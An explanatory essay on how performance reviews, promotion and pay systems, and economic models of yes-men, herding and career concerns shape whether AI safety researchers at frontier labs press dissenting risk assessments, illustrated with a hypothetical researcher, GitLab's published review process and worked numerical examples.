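# Performance reviews, career incentives and dissent in AI safety teams

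## How safety researchers are reviewed, promoted and heard

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ researchers to work out how dangerous those models are. A risk assessment is a researcher's or team's judgment of how likely a model is to cause serious harm and how well the safeguards would prevent it. The lab's leaders use it when they make a launch decision, which is a decision to train a model, use it inside the company or release it. Those leaders and the managers under them also decide the researcher's pay, whether she is promoted and whether she keeps her job. They do much of this through performance reviews.

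A hypothetical case shows how performance reviews and dissent can interact. A researcher has spent five weeks testing whether a new model can help someone with little training break into industrial control systems. The draft risk report rates that danger as low. Her last results came in late, and she now thinks the rating is wrong, because in a fifth of the runs the model helped a novice get well past the point the report describes. The release is eleven days away. Her manager has to sign the report and will also write her performance review in January.

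A manager and a researcher can both be honest and still read the same results differently, and the manager may be right. But the researcher has to decide how hard to press her view, knowing that the manager will rate her performance.

### From a test result to a launch decision

Labs divide the work differently, so this account is simplified. The process begins with the choice of tests. If a team has two weeks for testing, its results won't include a danger that takes four weeks to find, even if no one suppresses anything. The researcher then writes up her findings, and she may be the first person to soften them. She might write that the model gives "some help in some settings" because she can guess how a blunter sentence would be received. Silence means withholding a relevant concern, and it is hard to detect because the resulting write-up looks just like one from a researcher who had no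 concerns.

A team lead merges her pages with those of several colleagues, which inevitably loses some information. One person's estimate of one in ten and another's of one in a thousand can become "low to moderate", and a disagreement can end up in an appendix. The manager then signs the report. A safety committee or senior safety officer, if the lab has one, reads the report or a summary and can send it back. Finally, the leaders decide, considering revenue, competitors and the release date as well as the risk.

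Leaders who read the estimate of the researcher who ran the tests, disagree with it and release the model anyway have overruled her. That is within their job, and others can hold them accountable for it afterwards. A lab can survive a good deal of overruling. Softening her estimate to "low" in the report is worse, because leaders who never learn that she disagreed don't know what risk they have accepted when they release the model.

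Some findings reach a lab's leaders without passing through the researcher's manager. They may come from a red team, a group assigned to find faults in a system, plan or safety claim, whose members often work for the lab. They may also come from an outside assessor, an organisation the lab does not own that examines its models, safeguards or risk reports.

### Why the rating rests on a manager's judgment

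Most research managers have no objective measure that captures their staff's work, such as a sales manager's count of contracts. They rely instead on subjective evaluation, in which a superior rates the worker by judgment. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) gives the usual reasons for this. Objective measures may be expensive, inaccurate or unavailable, and a firm that bases pay on them alone can push people into doing whatever raises the number.

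Safety researchers are especially hard to judge by outcomes. The harms they work on are rare and tend to arrive late, often after that year's reviews have closed, and a prevented harm leaves no trace. If a researcher persuades the lab to delay a launch by a month and improve a filter, and nothing bad happens, the manager can't tell whether the filter stopped an attack or there was never going to be one. Bad risk assessments can also go unnoticed. If five launches each carry an independent 1% chance of disaster, there is about a 95% chance that all five go fine, so a researcher who called every one of them harmless would probably have a clean record. A manager can count papers, finished test suites or reports delivered on time, but these counts don't measure the quality of the risk assessments.

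Golman and Bhatia worked out what thin evidence does to ratings, even when the manager honestly wants to get them right. In their model, employees' true competence varies around an average x̄ with standard deviation θ. The manager sees only a signal y, which is true competence plus noise of standard deviation σ, and minds rating someone too low λ times as much as rating them too high. The rating z that suits this manager best is

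z = x̄ + (y − x̄) · θ²/(σ² + θ²) + √(2σ²θ²/(σ² + θ²)) · erf⁻¹((λ − 1)/(λ + 1))

The middle term pulls every rating towards the average, because part of any unusual result is luck. The last term (erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which comes from the normal distribution) is a margin the manager adds for fear of being unfair. In the worked example, the average is 50, θ is 8, σ is 6 and λ is 6. An employee whose work looks like a 60 gets a rating of 61.5, and one whose work looks like a 40 gets 48.7, so an apparent difference of 20 points shrinks to about 13.

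If the evidence is three times as noisy, with σ at 18, the same formula gives 59.5 and 56.2. That much noise is plausible for work whose results may never show. The two employees' ratings are then barely distinguishable, and both are well above average. Golman and Bhatia also cite evidence that real ratings bunch this way. In the 1980s, the drug company Merck placed the vast majority of its staff in the top five of thirteen categories.

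Their manager has no personal view about what the employee ought to have found. The manager who signed the draft risk report does.

### One review cycle, step by step

No frontier lab appears to have published its full review process, so the example here is GitLab, a software company that has published most of its process in an online staff handbook. GitLab wrote these rules for all its staff, without particular thought for people who assess catastrophic risk, so what follows about the researcher is inferred from a different kind of workplace.

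**Self-assessment.** Under GitLab's *Talent Assessment*, employees had from 12 to 23 January 2026 to describe their achievements, strengths and areas for improvement over the year. GitLab encourages this but doesn't require it. For the researcher in the case, the self-assessment is the only document in which her objection would appear in her own words, provided she can present her disagreement with the risk report as an achievement.

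**Peer comments.** Under GitLab's *360 Feedback*, an employee can ask for comments from three to five people who work with her. She suggests names, and her manager makes the final choice and later shares anonymous themes with her. GitLab wants the comments used for development and warns managers against using them to manage performance, though it also calls them part of the review process. A manager who has just read the comments may find it hard to use them only for development.

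**The manager's rating.** GitLab's managers had from 26 to 30 January to complete their ratings. They rate performance as Developing, Performing or Exceeding, with a suggested weight of 60% on job responsibilities and 40% on the company's competencies. They also rate "growth potential" on three levels, and the two ratings together form a nine-box grid. Growth potential includes self-awareness, which GitLab defines partly as a sense of how a person's conclusions will affect other people's willingness to collaborate. When the job is to reach unwelcome conclusions, this criterion gives managers an acceptable-sounding reason to record friction as a weakness, though it is reasonable for most jobs.

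Managers then hold a calibration meeting to compare and adjust the ratings they propose for their staff. GitLab spent most of February on this step. The company expects roughly 10% of employees to be rated Developing, 60–65% Performing and 25% Exceeding, with about 5% too new to rate. It says this distribution is expected, not forced, and that managers may justify exceptions. But GitLab's *Development Talent Assessment Process*, written for one large department's 2023 round, made directors responsible for fitting their teams to the distribution before the department-wide meeting.

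The meetings concentrate on outliers. In that department, managers brought two or three supporting points for each person. Leaders may also comment on people they have worked with from other functions, and everyone keeps the discussion confidential. At the lab in the case, this process could hurt the researcher because her manager would choose the few points that represent her year's work. She would not be in the meeting, but the head of the product whose launch she nearly delayed might be. However, a second manager could also use the meeting to say that her warning was well founded and that the low rating looks like resentment. GitLab's stated purpose is to get beyond the opinion of one direct manager, and this may sometimes work.

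**Promotion.** Managers nominated people for promotion in the same January window. GitLab's *Promotions and Transfers*, which the company has marked as under review, calls for a document of at most three pages with the candidate's three most impactful results and a business justification for the higher post. Leaders compare the candidates twice a year. GitLab's sample result is a guide to reorganising teams, which was followed by a rise in the score that measures how well reorganisations go. Safety researchers who prevent a harm have no similar score to cite.

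**Pay.** New pay took effect on 1 May. GitLab's guidelines for the 2024 round, given in its *Annual Compensation Review Cycle*, were no rise for employees rated Developing, 2–5% for Performing and 4–8% for Exceeding. The size of share grants depended on growth potential. Employees learn their ratings at the end of April, after the cycle has closed and GitLab no longer allows changes. An employee who disagrees can discuss the rating with their manager. GitLab advises managers to listen and stay curious without expecting the rating to change.

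A researcher deciding in October how hard to press can therefore anticipate all of this. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the way that wanting a good reputation with current and future employers affects how people behave now. These concerns can influence her even if no one threatens her. The outcome also depends on who her manager is by January, and reorganisations such as those of OpenAI's safety teams can leave a researcher with a manager who never saw her work.

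### What the labs have made public

The public facts about the labs come mostly from job advertisements, a few accounts by named staff and press reports of internal memos.

Anthropic runs performance reviews twice a year, according to its undated advertisement for a *Performance and Talent Program Manager*. The advertisement also mentions promotions and "performance pulses", which it does not explain. The person hired will revise the calibration process, rating scale and promotion criteria as the company grows. An apparently earlier advertisement, for a *Performance Programs Lead*, was for someone to build performance systems "from the ground up". The process is young and may change between cycles, so an employee's description from two years ago is weak evidence of how it works today.

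Job titles at Anthropic reveal little about rank. In 2025 its careers page, *Join the team*, stated that all research and engineering hires shared the title "Member of Technical Staff". A later version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, omits that line but still says that engineers do research and researchers do engineering. The company has also advertised for a "Staff" engineer, in *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, and its advertisement for the performance manager refers to internal job levels. A shared title can make it easier for a junior person to contradict a senior one in a meeting, but the levels still exist and someone still decides who is promoted.

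*Inside OpenAI* (Ojstersek, 2026), the best recent account for OpenAI, is based on a conversation with Sulman Choudhry, the head of engineering for ChatGPT. Managers give feedback continuously, discuss people in small calibration sessions and can promote someone at any time of year. Review cycles sometimes become a formality, and managers sometimes cancel them. This describes product engineers, and safety researchers may have a different experience. If the same system applies to them, a researcher can earn recognition for a good warning within weeks, but she has fewer written records to consult if she later suspects she was denied a promotion because of an objection she raised.

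OpenAI has also been adding structure. Its *Senior Talent & Succession Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from March, describes talent reviews that identify "top, critical, and developing talent" and mentions performance-related bonuses for eligible employees. Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), written three weeks after he left the company, reports that leaders had historically risen by having good ideas and carrying them out, and that presentation and political skill counted for less than elsewhere. French-Owen helped launch a coding product and left on good terms, so he is describing a system that worked for him. He adds that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. This affects careers because a researcher without publications depends more on what her current managers will say about her.

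Meta's system is the most fully documented of the four, thanks to a leak. Angelo (2026), in *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort*, summarises internal documents that Business Insider obtained about a new programme named Checkpoint, with two cycles a year:

| Rating | Expected share of staff | Multiplier on the base bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | about 20% | 200% |
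| Excellent | 70% | 115% |
| Needs Improvement | around 7% | up to 50% |
| Not Meeting Expectations | around 3% | none |

A few top performers can reach 300%. Meta's criteria have changed more than its categories. In November 2025 its head of people told staff that reviews would consider their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). By September 2026 the company had told them that how much they used AI tools would no longer count, according to Caijing's *Meta取消员工AI使用量与绩效挂钩机制* (2026). These rules apply to the whole company.

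In 2025 and 2026, neither Google DeepMind nor any named member of its staff seems to have publicly described how the company reviews its safety researchers.

The largest gap is that none of the four companies has published the criteria it uses to rate safety staff. Outsiders cannot find out whether a well-argued warning counts as a result, or how the rating is affected if the warning turns out to be mistaken. The companies also have not disclosed whether the person who signs a risk report rates the people who contributed to it, as in the invented case, or whether researchers who objected to a launch later received lower ratings than colleagues who did not. A lab could quickly answer that last question from its own records.

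### Leaving, speaking and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that stops them from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to work. A credible threat to leave makes leaders listen, but where leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to leave first, and leaders no longer hear their complaints.

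Hirschman also saw that people who leave an organisation whose output affects everybody still live with what it does. A customer who gives up on a bad restaurant is done with it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. He had in mind members of the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed, telling themselves they could do more good inside. A safety researcher who quits a lab is in much the same position as an official who resigns, since the lab will release the model anyway and she will live with the consequences.

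In a workplace, voice means raising a problem, an idea or a disagreement with people who could act on it. Promotive voice means proposing an improvement, such as a better test for the next model, while prohibitive voice means warning of harm or asking for something to stop. The researcher with the late results is using prohibitive voice eleven days before a deadline, and she would probably find that harder than suggesting a better test.

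People also use the word "dissent" to mean three different things, and arguments about particular cases often go wrong because the parties mean different things by it.

Disagreement over a specific launch concerns one model and one date, and somebody has the power to settle it. Achiam (2023), a researcher at OpenAI, recalled telling the chief executive, Sam Altman, in front of colleagues in 2020 that releasing something was a terrible idea. Altman took the objection seriously and asked for advice, but Achiam still worried for a long time about having got into trouble. The account should be discounted somewhat, because Achiam was still an employee and was publicly praising Altman days after the board had removed him and he had returned. The worry is more credible than the rest because it did not add to the praise. Achiam had also come to think that OpenAI's releases had done more good than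 harm, but an objection can deserve a serious hearing even if the person who made it later changes their mind.

Worry about AI in general is different from an objection to a specific release. A researcher may believe that the whole industry is moving too fast and still agree that a particular model is safe to release. No launch committee can resolve the general worry. The danger is that a manager mistakes a specific objection for this general worry ("she thinks that about every model") and stops reading before reaching the data.

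Disclosing confidential information is a separate act that may accompany either of these or neither. Most people who disagree with a launch never do it, and wanting to speak publicly does not make someone a leaker. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's, but found that they had become too much and left. Brundage also found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working inside it every day, a problem that no change to a review form would remove.

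The distinction between raising a concern and disclosing information outside the lab matters most when a lab punishes someone. Retaliation is punishing a person because they raised a concern. Suppose a researcher presses her objection in October, sends her test results to a friend at another company in November and loses her job in December. The lab's leaders can say, perhaps truthfully, that they dismissed her for the disclosure. Her colleagues may know only about the objection and the dismissal. If they keep their own doubts to themselves because of what happened to her, that is a chilling effect, even if they have misunderstood why she was dismissed.

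## When a manager's judgment rewards agreement

A researcher may slant her report towards her manager's opinion even when the manager is fair, holds no grudges and wants the truth. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how subjective evaluation alone can cause this. The theory is about firms in general, so applying it to safety teams is an inference.

### How the model works

A worker has to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how dangerous an AI system is. She can learn about it only through effort, and the harder she works, the more accurate her evidence becomes. Her manager can't observe that effort. The manager also has an estimate, based on rougher evidence, and nothing that happens later will show which of them was closer.

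The firm wants to pay an employee for good work, so it needs a measure that improves as she works harder. Accuracy would be ideal, but nobody will ever learn the right answer, so the firm can only compare her report with her manager's estimate. The economist Robin Hanson explains in a blog post, *Why Yes Men*, that the manager then has to reward her for coming close to that estimate.

This works reasonably well while she doesn't know what the manager thinks. Both of them are trying to estimate the same thing, so a careful estimate will usually be closer to the manager's than a careless one. But if she can find out the manager's opinion, from a remark in a meeting or the wording of a draft, she can earn more by moving her report towards it.

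A manager can reward agreement without being vain. When a report's findings are far from what the manager expected, and the manager knows nothing else about the report, there is an honest reason to suspect carelessness, because careless work produces large gaps more often than careful work does. The researcher can predict that suspicion and protect herself by reporting findings closer to what the manager expects.

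### A worked example

Take the researcher who tested whether a model could help a novice break into industrial control systems, and suppose the lab scores that danger from 0 to 10. Before the tests, every score seems equally likely (a flat prior). Her evidence points to 8 and has an error variance of 1, meaning that its squared distance from the truth averages 1. The manager's evidence has an error variance of 4. She can also guess the manager's opinion, which seems to be 3, but her guess adds an error with a variance of 1. All of these errors are independent.

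If she wants the best estimate of the danger, she should use both numbers and give each a weight inversely proportional to its error variance. Her own evidence has a variance of 1. Her reading of the manager's opinion has a variance of 5 as a guide to the danger, because it contains the manager's error as well as her misreading. So the weights are five to one in favour of her evidence:

honest estimate = 0.83 × 8 + 0.17 × 3 ≈ 7.2

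If she wants to match the manager, the weights swap. Her reading of the manager's opinion now has an error variance of only 1, while her own evidence has one of 5 as a guide to what the manager thinks:

best match = 0.17 × 8 + 0.83 × 3 ≈ 3.8

With the same evidence and the same guess about the manager's opinion, she would report 7.2 or 3.8, depending on what the lab pays her for. If she had no idea what the manager thought, her evidence would also be her best guide to the manager's opinion, and she would earn the most by reporting an honest 8.

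More generally, if her evidence has variance a, the manager's has variance b and her misreading of the manager's opinion has variance c, the two reports differ by a fraction b/(a + b + c) of the gap between her evidence and the opinion she perceives. Here that is two thirds of 5 points. The fraction grows as the manager's evidence gets worse, so she has the most reason to defer to the managers who know least. Better testing lowers a, which also raises the fraction. If her evidence were perfect, the honest report would be 8 and the best match would be 4.0.

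The next table gives the average squared gap between her report and the manager's opinion. A bonus for closeness would depend on this gap. Careless testing here means testing that produces evidence with an error variance of 4.

| What she does | Average squared gap |
|---|---|
| Tests carelessly, doesn't know the manager's opinion | 8 |
| Tests carefully, doesn't know the manager's opinion | 5 |
| Tests carefully, knows roughly what the manager thinks, reports honestly | 3.5 |
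| Runs no tests and repeats what the manager seems to think | 1 |
| Tests carelessly and matches the manager | 0.89 |
| Tests carefully and matches the manager | 0.83 |

If she doesn't know the manager's opinion, careful testing narrows the gap by 3. If she can read it, careful testing narrows the gap by about 0.06, and she would do far better running no tests than testing carefully and reporting honestly.

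A shrewd manager might expect this and try to work backwards from the 3.8 to her evidence. But the manager doesn't know exactly how she read their opinion, and because her report gives her evidence so little weight, working backwards multiplies any misreading by five. The recovered evidence has an error variance of 26 instead of 1. Combining it with what the manager already knew cuts the variance of the final estimate from 4 to about 3.5, whereas an honest report would have cut it to about 0.8. Most of the value of her five weeks of testing is lost, even though nobody told an outright lie about a test result.

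### Effort against honesty

A lab wants its researchers to test thoroughly and to report what they find. These aims conflict when a bonus depends on the manager's opinion, because increasing the reward for good work also increases the reward for agreeing with the manager. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. On a flat salary, a researcher gains nothing by moving from 7.2 to 3.8 to get closer to her manager's view, but she also gains nothing by testing carefully.

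The price is probably lower for a safety team than for most. People who took the job because they worry about the risks may test carefully without a bonus. But a flat bonus removes only part of the incentive, because the manager still influences who gets promoted and who keeps a job. (Her reputation with people other than the manager matters too, and it can pull the other way.)

Competition for a promotion can be enough to create yes-men. *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007) models employees who compete for a promotion and use private information to make investment decisions. Their decisions agree too much with the supervisor's preconceptions when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards. Both conditions seem likely in the weeks before a launch. Yet one of the paper's proposed remedies is a larger pay rise for the winner, which is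 close to the opposite of Prendergast's advice. Theory doesn't settle whether a lab should strengthen or weaken the link between ratings and rewards, and the claim that economics recommends flat pay for safety teams relies on one model.

Nyman and Cummins also suggest evaluation by a committee, so that any single supervisor's prior opinion counts for less. A calibration meeting might do this, but it won't help much if the other managers defer to the researcher's manager or if they all started with the same opinion about the launch.

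Pay for research can also push an adviser to exaggerate. In Häfner and Taylor's *On young Turks and yes men* (2022), an adviser tells a decision-maker how much to invest in a project. Rewarding her for doing the research gives her a reason to overstate the size of her results when the project is expensive and understate it when the project is cheap, though she still reports their direction truthfully. On expensive projects, the decision-maker does best to commit in advance to ignoring extreme recommendations. So a leader who suspects that a frightening report is exaggerated isn't necessarily being defensive. But ignoring extreme warnings would be a bad policy for catastrophic risk, because those are the warnings a lab most needs to hear.

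Prendergast also expects conformity to make decisions more centralised, and the worked example suggests why. A manager who receives an honest report should give the researcher's evidence about 80% of the weight in the final estimate. If the manager knows that she is trying to match their opinion, the evidence they can recover from her report deserves only about 13%. Ignoring her is then reasonable, and the decision rests on the manager's opinion even though the researcher has better evidence. To an outsider, the manager would seem not to listen to the safety team, but the problem may have started when the team learned not to say much.

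### Can a better contract remove the problem?

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a firm does not have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that what they call an integrity contract gets the worker both to exert effort and to report truthfully, with no loss of efficiency. Köhler (2004) also finds that it is not in general best to reward an expert when someone confirms her recommendation. Köhler attributes the practice to employers not knowing what it costs the expert to make her information more precise.

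The worked example shows how a contract might manage this, though it is an illustration and not Ewerhart and Schmitz's own contract. The lab asks the researcher for two numbers, her own evidence and her reading of the manager's opinion. It predicts the manager's opinion by weighting them 0.17 and 0.83, and pays her according to how close the prediction is. If she truthfully answers 8 and 3, the prediction is 3.8, which is the best she can do. Being honest therefore doesn't reduce her pay, and the lab learns that her own evidence was 8.

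The weakness is that she also loses nothing by being dishonest. If she answers 3 and 4, the prediction is again 3.8 and her pay is the same. Any small outside pressure, such as not wanting to be the person who delayed the release, could affect which pair of numbers she gives.

The contract would also need much larger stakes. Once she knows the manager's opinion, careful testing improves her prediction so little that the lab would have to pay about 54 times as much per unit of accuracy to give her the same incentive to work as before. In theory it could do that with large bonuses and fines. *Buying Opinions* (2022), a general analysis of contracts for acquiring information, finds that an employer can always write a contract under which an agent learns exactly what the employer wants her to learn and reports it honestly. But if the employer can't impose penalties and the agent has poor alternatives,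 this is efficient only when the employer doesn't ask her to learn too much. Labs don't fine researchers for bad forecasts. Many safety researchers do have good alternatives, which eases that constraint somewhat, but *Buying Opinions* also finds that an agent who can quit after learning something can generally extract extra pay.

Other conditions look harder to meet. The lab would have to know roughly how accurate each person's evidence is, and nobody knows that for rare catastrophes. The manager would have to record a sincere opinion and not revise it after seeing the employee's. Someone would also need the power to change the contract. Kamphorst and Swank (2012), in *The Role of Performance Appraisals in Motivating Employees*, point out that the people who appraise staff don't always have a say in how the firm pays them. A head of safety who works under a company-wide rating scale and bonus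 table doesn't have that say.

Theories of this kind also tend to assume that the expert cares only about her reward. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to get honest opinions when nobody can check them, explicitly assumes that the respondent doesn't care what the other side does with the information. A safety researcher usually cares a great deal. This might make her more honest than the theory predicts, or tempt her to report a 9 because she thinks leaders will discount whatever she writes.

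Even the more inventive mechanisms don't transfer well. *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (2018) deals with a buyer who needs one expert to value an object and can't check the answer. Its solution is to sell the expert the object with a small probability, so that a false valuation could cost the expert money. This doesn't work when a lab asks a researcher to assess the risk of an attack on a power station, because the lab can't sell the researcher that risk.

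Ewerhart and Schmitz are right that the trade-off isn't inevitable. But no frontier lab has published anything resembling an integrity contract, and annual ratings tied to bonuses are much closer to the arrangement Prendergast described.

### Judging the method and checking the claim

A more useful objection is that managers can judge how someone reached a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. A commenter on Hanson's post complained that the model leaves this out. A manager can read the logs, ask why the researcher chose those tasks, and have a colleague repeat a dozen runs. If the work holds up, the manager can rate it highly while disagreeing with the conclusion, so the researcher no longer needs to be close to the manager's opinion to get credit.

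How much a manager's judgment rewards agreement depends on how hard it is to check a subordinate's work. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a restatement of Prendergast's argument, adds that a subordinate with unwelcome findings risks an audit of her reasoning, which causes friction and uses up goodwill. It also argues that audits in complex organisations nearly always take a lot of resources, so managers fall back on what they already believed. "Nearly always" seems too strong for a team whose work consists of code and recorded test runs. A more likely problem is that managers examine only the reports that surprise them, in which case agreeing still saves the researcher a week of questions.

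Some risk claims are also checked later, so one of the model's assumptions doesn't hold for them. Another team could test a claim like "The model got a novice past this point in a fifth of the runs" within days. If the claim is that a safeguard will hold, users may settle the question soon after release. But a few years without serious harm can't settle the claim that "the risk of serious harm is low". Others can therefore check the researcher's test results, but mostly can't check the rating in the report. The pull towards the manager's opinion should be strongest at the step from the results to the rating, where "a fifth of the runs" becomes "low".

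Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that markets limit the problem because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, and that the real problem therefore lies in government. This argument may hold for a company that misjudges demand for a car, but it is much weaker for rare harms that fall largely on people who aren't customers.

Hanson objects that if the model fully explained yes-men, bosses would hide their opinions until the last moment, because revealing them removes subordinates' incentive to work. Yet real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The second explanation could apply to a lab. A manager whose team openly disagrees with the draft risk report may seem to the lab's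 leaders to have lost control of the team. That manager would then have a personal reason to want agreement, which Prendergast's fair manager lacks.

Managers also have a legitimate reason to speak up. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models a manager who can share what she knows before a worker starts investigating. Sharing saves the worker from rediscovering it and points the search in a useful direction, but it can also weaken the worker's reason to look further. The manager may therefore conceal what she knows, and a worker who suspects this puts in less effort even when the manager knows nothing. In the model, a manager who could commit to a policy beforehand would share more often. For a safety team, this is a reason not to withhold earlier test results from researchers. The team can still have researchers write down their estimates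 before leaders give theirs.

Not every workplace rewards agreement. Another commenter on Hanson's post said they had worked in places where disagreeing with management was fashionable, partly because engineers like to look cleverer than their bosses, and thought this might be more common in engineering and applied science. This is one person's recollection, but it may apply to AI labs, which employ many engineers.

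### A laboratory experiment

In *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012) looked for yes-man behaviour among 500 students in Lyon. Each student first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. The students then played in groups of one manager and three workers. The workers answered quiz questions, and the manager, who earned a fixed wage, gave one of them 10 points and the other two 5 each. The manager could look at the quiz scores and the workers' opinions on one of the four topics.

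In one version of the experiment, workers learned the manager's opinion and could change their own before the manager saw it. When the two differed, workers moved towards the manager's opinion in 56.6% of cases. To find out how much of this was done for the pay, Robin and colleagues ran another version in which a random draw, rather than the manager, decided it, and the figure fell to 31.6%. So some people move towards a manager's opinion even with nothing to gain, but many more do so when the manager decides their pay.

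Workers had reason to agree with their managers. When workers couldn't change their opinions, having the opinion closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of the higher payment by about 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for having the best quiz score. When managers knew that workers could adjust their opinions, the advantage of agreeing fell to about 10 points. Of the 71 managers whom the researchers could classify, 20 rewarded only the score, 22 rewarded both score and agreement, 10 rewarded only agreement and 15 rewarded neither. The other four penalised good scores or agreement.

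Robin and colleagues then tested some remedies. Charging workers one point to change their opinion raised the share who kept it from 37% to 64%. Paying managers according to their workers' scores and making the quiz less noisy both led managers to give more weight to performance, but neither made workers conform less. If the same holds in an AI lab, improving managers' incentives may not be enough to stop staff from conforming to their views.

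The experiment shows that managers with discretion over pay sometimes reward agreement for its own sake, and that workers expect them to. In a safety team, this would add to the pressure Prendergast described. The experiment doesn't test Prendergast's model directly, because a taste for reggae has no right answer and the opinions had nothing to do with the quiz, so no manager could have read disagreement as a sign of careless work. The students also met a new group each round, whereas a researcher may work for the same manager for years.

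### Spotting the conditions in a real team

The answers to these questions should come from records where possible, since a manager and a researcher may remember the same month differently.

- Which claims in the last risk report could someone check before the next review, and did anyone check them?
- Had the person who rates the researcher already taken a position on the answer when she started testing?
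- Could she tell what that position was before she wrote her estimate?
- Did anyone competent examine her method, and do reports that agree with the manager get the same scrutiny as those that don't?
- Can the manager name someone who disagreed with them on a major risk rating and still got a good review?
- Between first drafts and signed reports, do estimates move towards the manager's opinion more often than new evidence explains?

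## What a researcher stands to lose or gain by disagreeing

A researcher deciding whether to object to a launch has a reputation to protect, even if her salary is flat and her manager has no opinion about the launch. The people who decide whether to promote her, or to hire her elsewhere, will judge her partly by whether she objected and what happened afterwards. She may also lose shares in the lab if she has to leave.

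### Reputation and effort

The economist Bengt Holmström developed the standard model of career concerns. In it, employers can't observe a worker's ability, only her results, which also depend on effort and luck. Each year they revise their estimate of her ability and adjust her pay, so she works harder than this year's pay alone would justify. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it when they judge her results, but she can't stop, because they would take weaker results as a sign of low ability.

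The less employers know about her, the stronger this incentive is. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, a study of the US Federal Reserve, give Holmström's condition for her best level of effort, a:

g′(a) = Σ βˢ · h_ε / (h + s·h_ε), summed over s = 1, 2, 3, …

The left side is how burdensome a little more effort is to her. On the right, h is how much employers already know about her ability, h_ε is how much they learn from one more year's results, and β is the value she puts on next year relative to this one. The fraction is the weight that employers will still give this year's results s years from now. Suppose β is 0.9 and employers learn as much from one year's results as they knew when she started. The right side is then about 1.56 for a newcomer and 0.31 for someone with twenty years of results, so the newcomer's incentive is five times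 as strong. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

Career concerns help a lab if they make its researchers test more carefully, but they can do harm when a researcher also has to give an opinion.

### Agreeing with the person who spoke first

Managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investment decisions and ignore their own information, as Scharfstein and Stein (1990) show in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, two people decide one after the other, and neither knows whether they are skilled or unskilled. Onlookers judge their skill by what they decided and how it turned out.

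In a hypothetical safety team, half of the researchers are skilled and their tests give the right answer 90% of the time. The other half do no better than a coin toss, so the team's tests are right 70% of the time on average. Everyone starts by thinking there is a 40% chance that a model is dangerous. A researcher's colleague tests the model and reports that it is safe, which lowers the chance to 22%. The researcher's own tests then point to danger, which brings it back to 40%.

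Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance of danger. The lab's leaders would certainly want to know that. But if she has to give a verdict, and people will judge her by whether it proves right, "safe" is the better choice for her reputation. Suppose onlookers assume that she simply reports what her tests found. She can expect them to eventually put the chance that she is skilled at 36% on average if she says "dangerous", and 45% if she says "safe".

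Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required skilled people to make some of the same mistakes, so that being wrong together looks like bad luck. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that herding requires this only in special cases. The second researcher in the example has a reason to copy the first even though they make their mistakes independently, and shared mistakes would strengthen that reason.

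Safety work makes disagreeing riskier for a researcher, because a sound warning often looks wrong afterward. A model with a 40% chance of causing serious harm will more likely than not cause none. The pressure to stay quiet is probably weaker if the lab asks for a probability, since the researcher can then report 40% without seeming to predict disaster.

### Why an honest adviser may withhold a true warning

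A researcher may also worry about seeming biased. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Morris describes a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other matters. She therefore recommends a policy she thinks is mistaken. She would do this even if she didn't care about status or pay, because she wants people to listen to her later.

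Safety advisers at a lab have reason to avoid being labelled "alarmist". Suppose that 20% of them warn about every model, and the rest warn only in the 10% of cases where the danger is real. If 1,000 advisers each review a different model, all 200 alarmists warn, and so do 80 of the other 800. Alarmists therefore give 200 of the 280 warnings, and a single warning raises the chance that an adviser is an alarmist from 20% to 71%.

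The next table shows what this does to her later advice, if nobody finds out whether her earlier warnings were right.

| What she has done so far | Chance that she is an alarmist | Chance of real danger that leaders infer from her next warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 36% |
| Warned once | 71% | 13% |
| Warned twice in a row | 96% | 10% |
| Kept quiet once | 0% | 100% |

After a researcher has given two warnings, leaders learn almost nothing from a third, because they would have assumed 10% anyway. If she kept quiet the first time, they would believe her completely.

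Being right doesn't fully repair the damage. If honest advisers miss one real danger in five, a warning that proves correct still raises the chance that its author is an alarmist from 20% to 24%, because alarmists never miss one. And if she keeps quiet about a danger that later proves real, leaders conclude that she is honest and overlooked it. (In practice they might also think less of her competence, which the model leaves out.)

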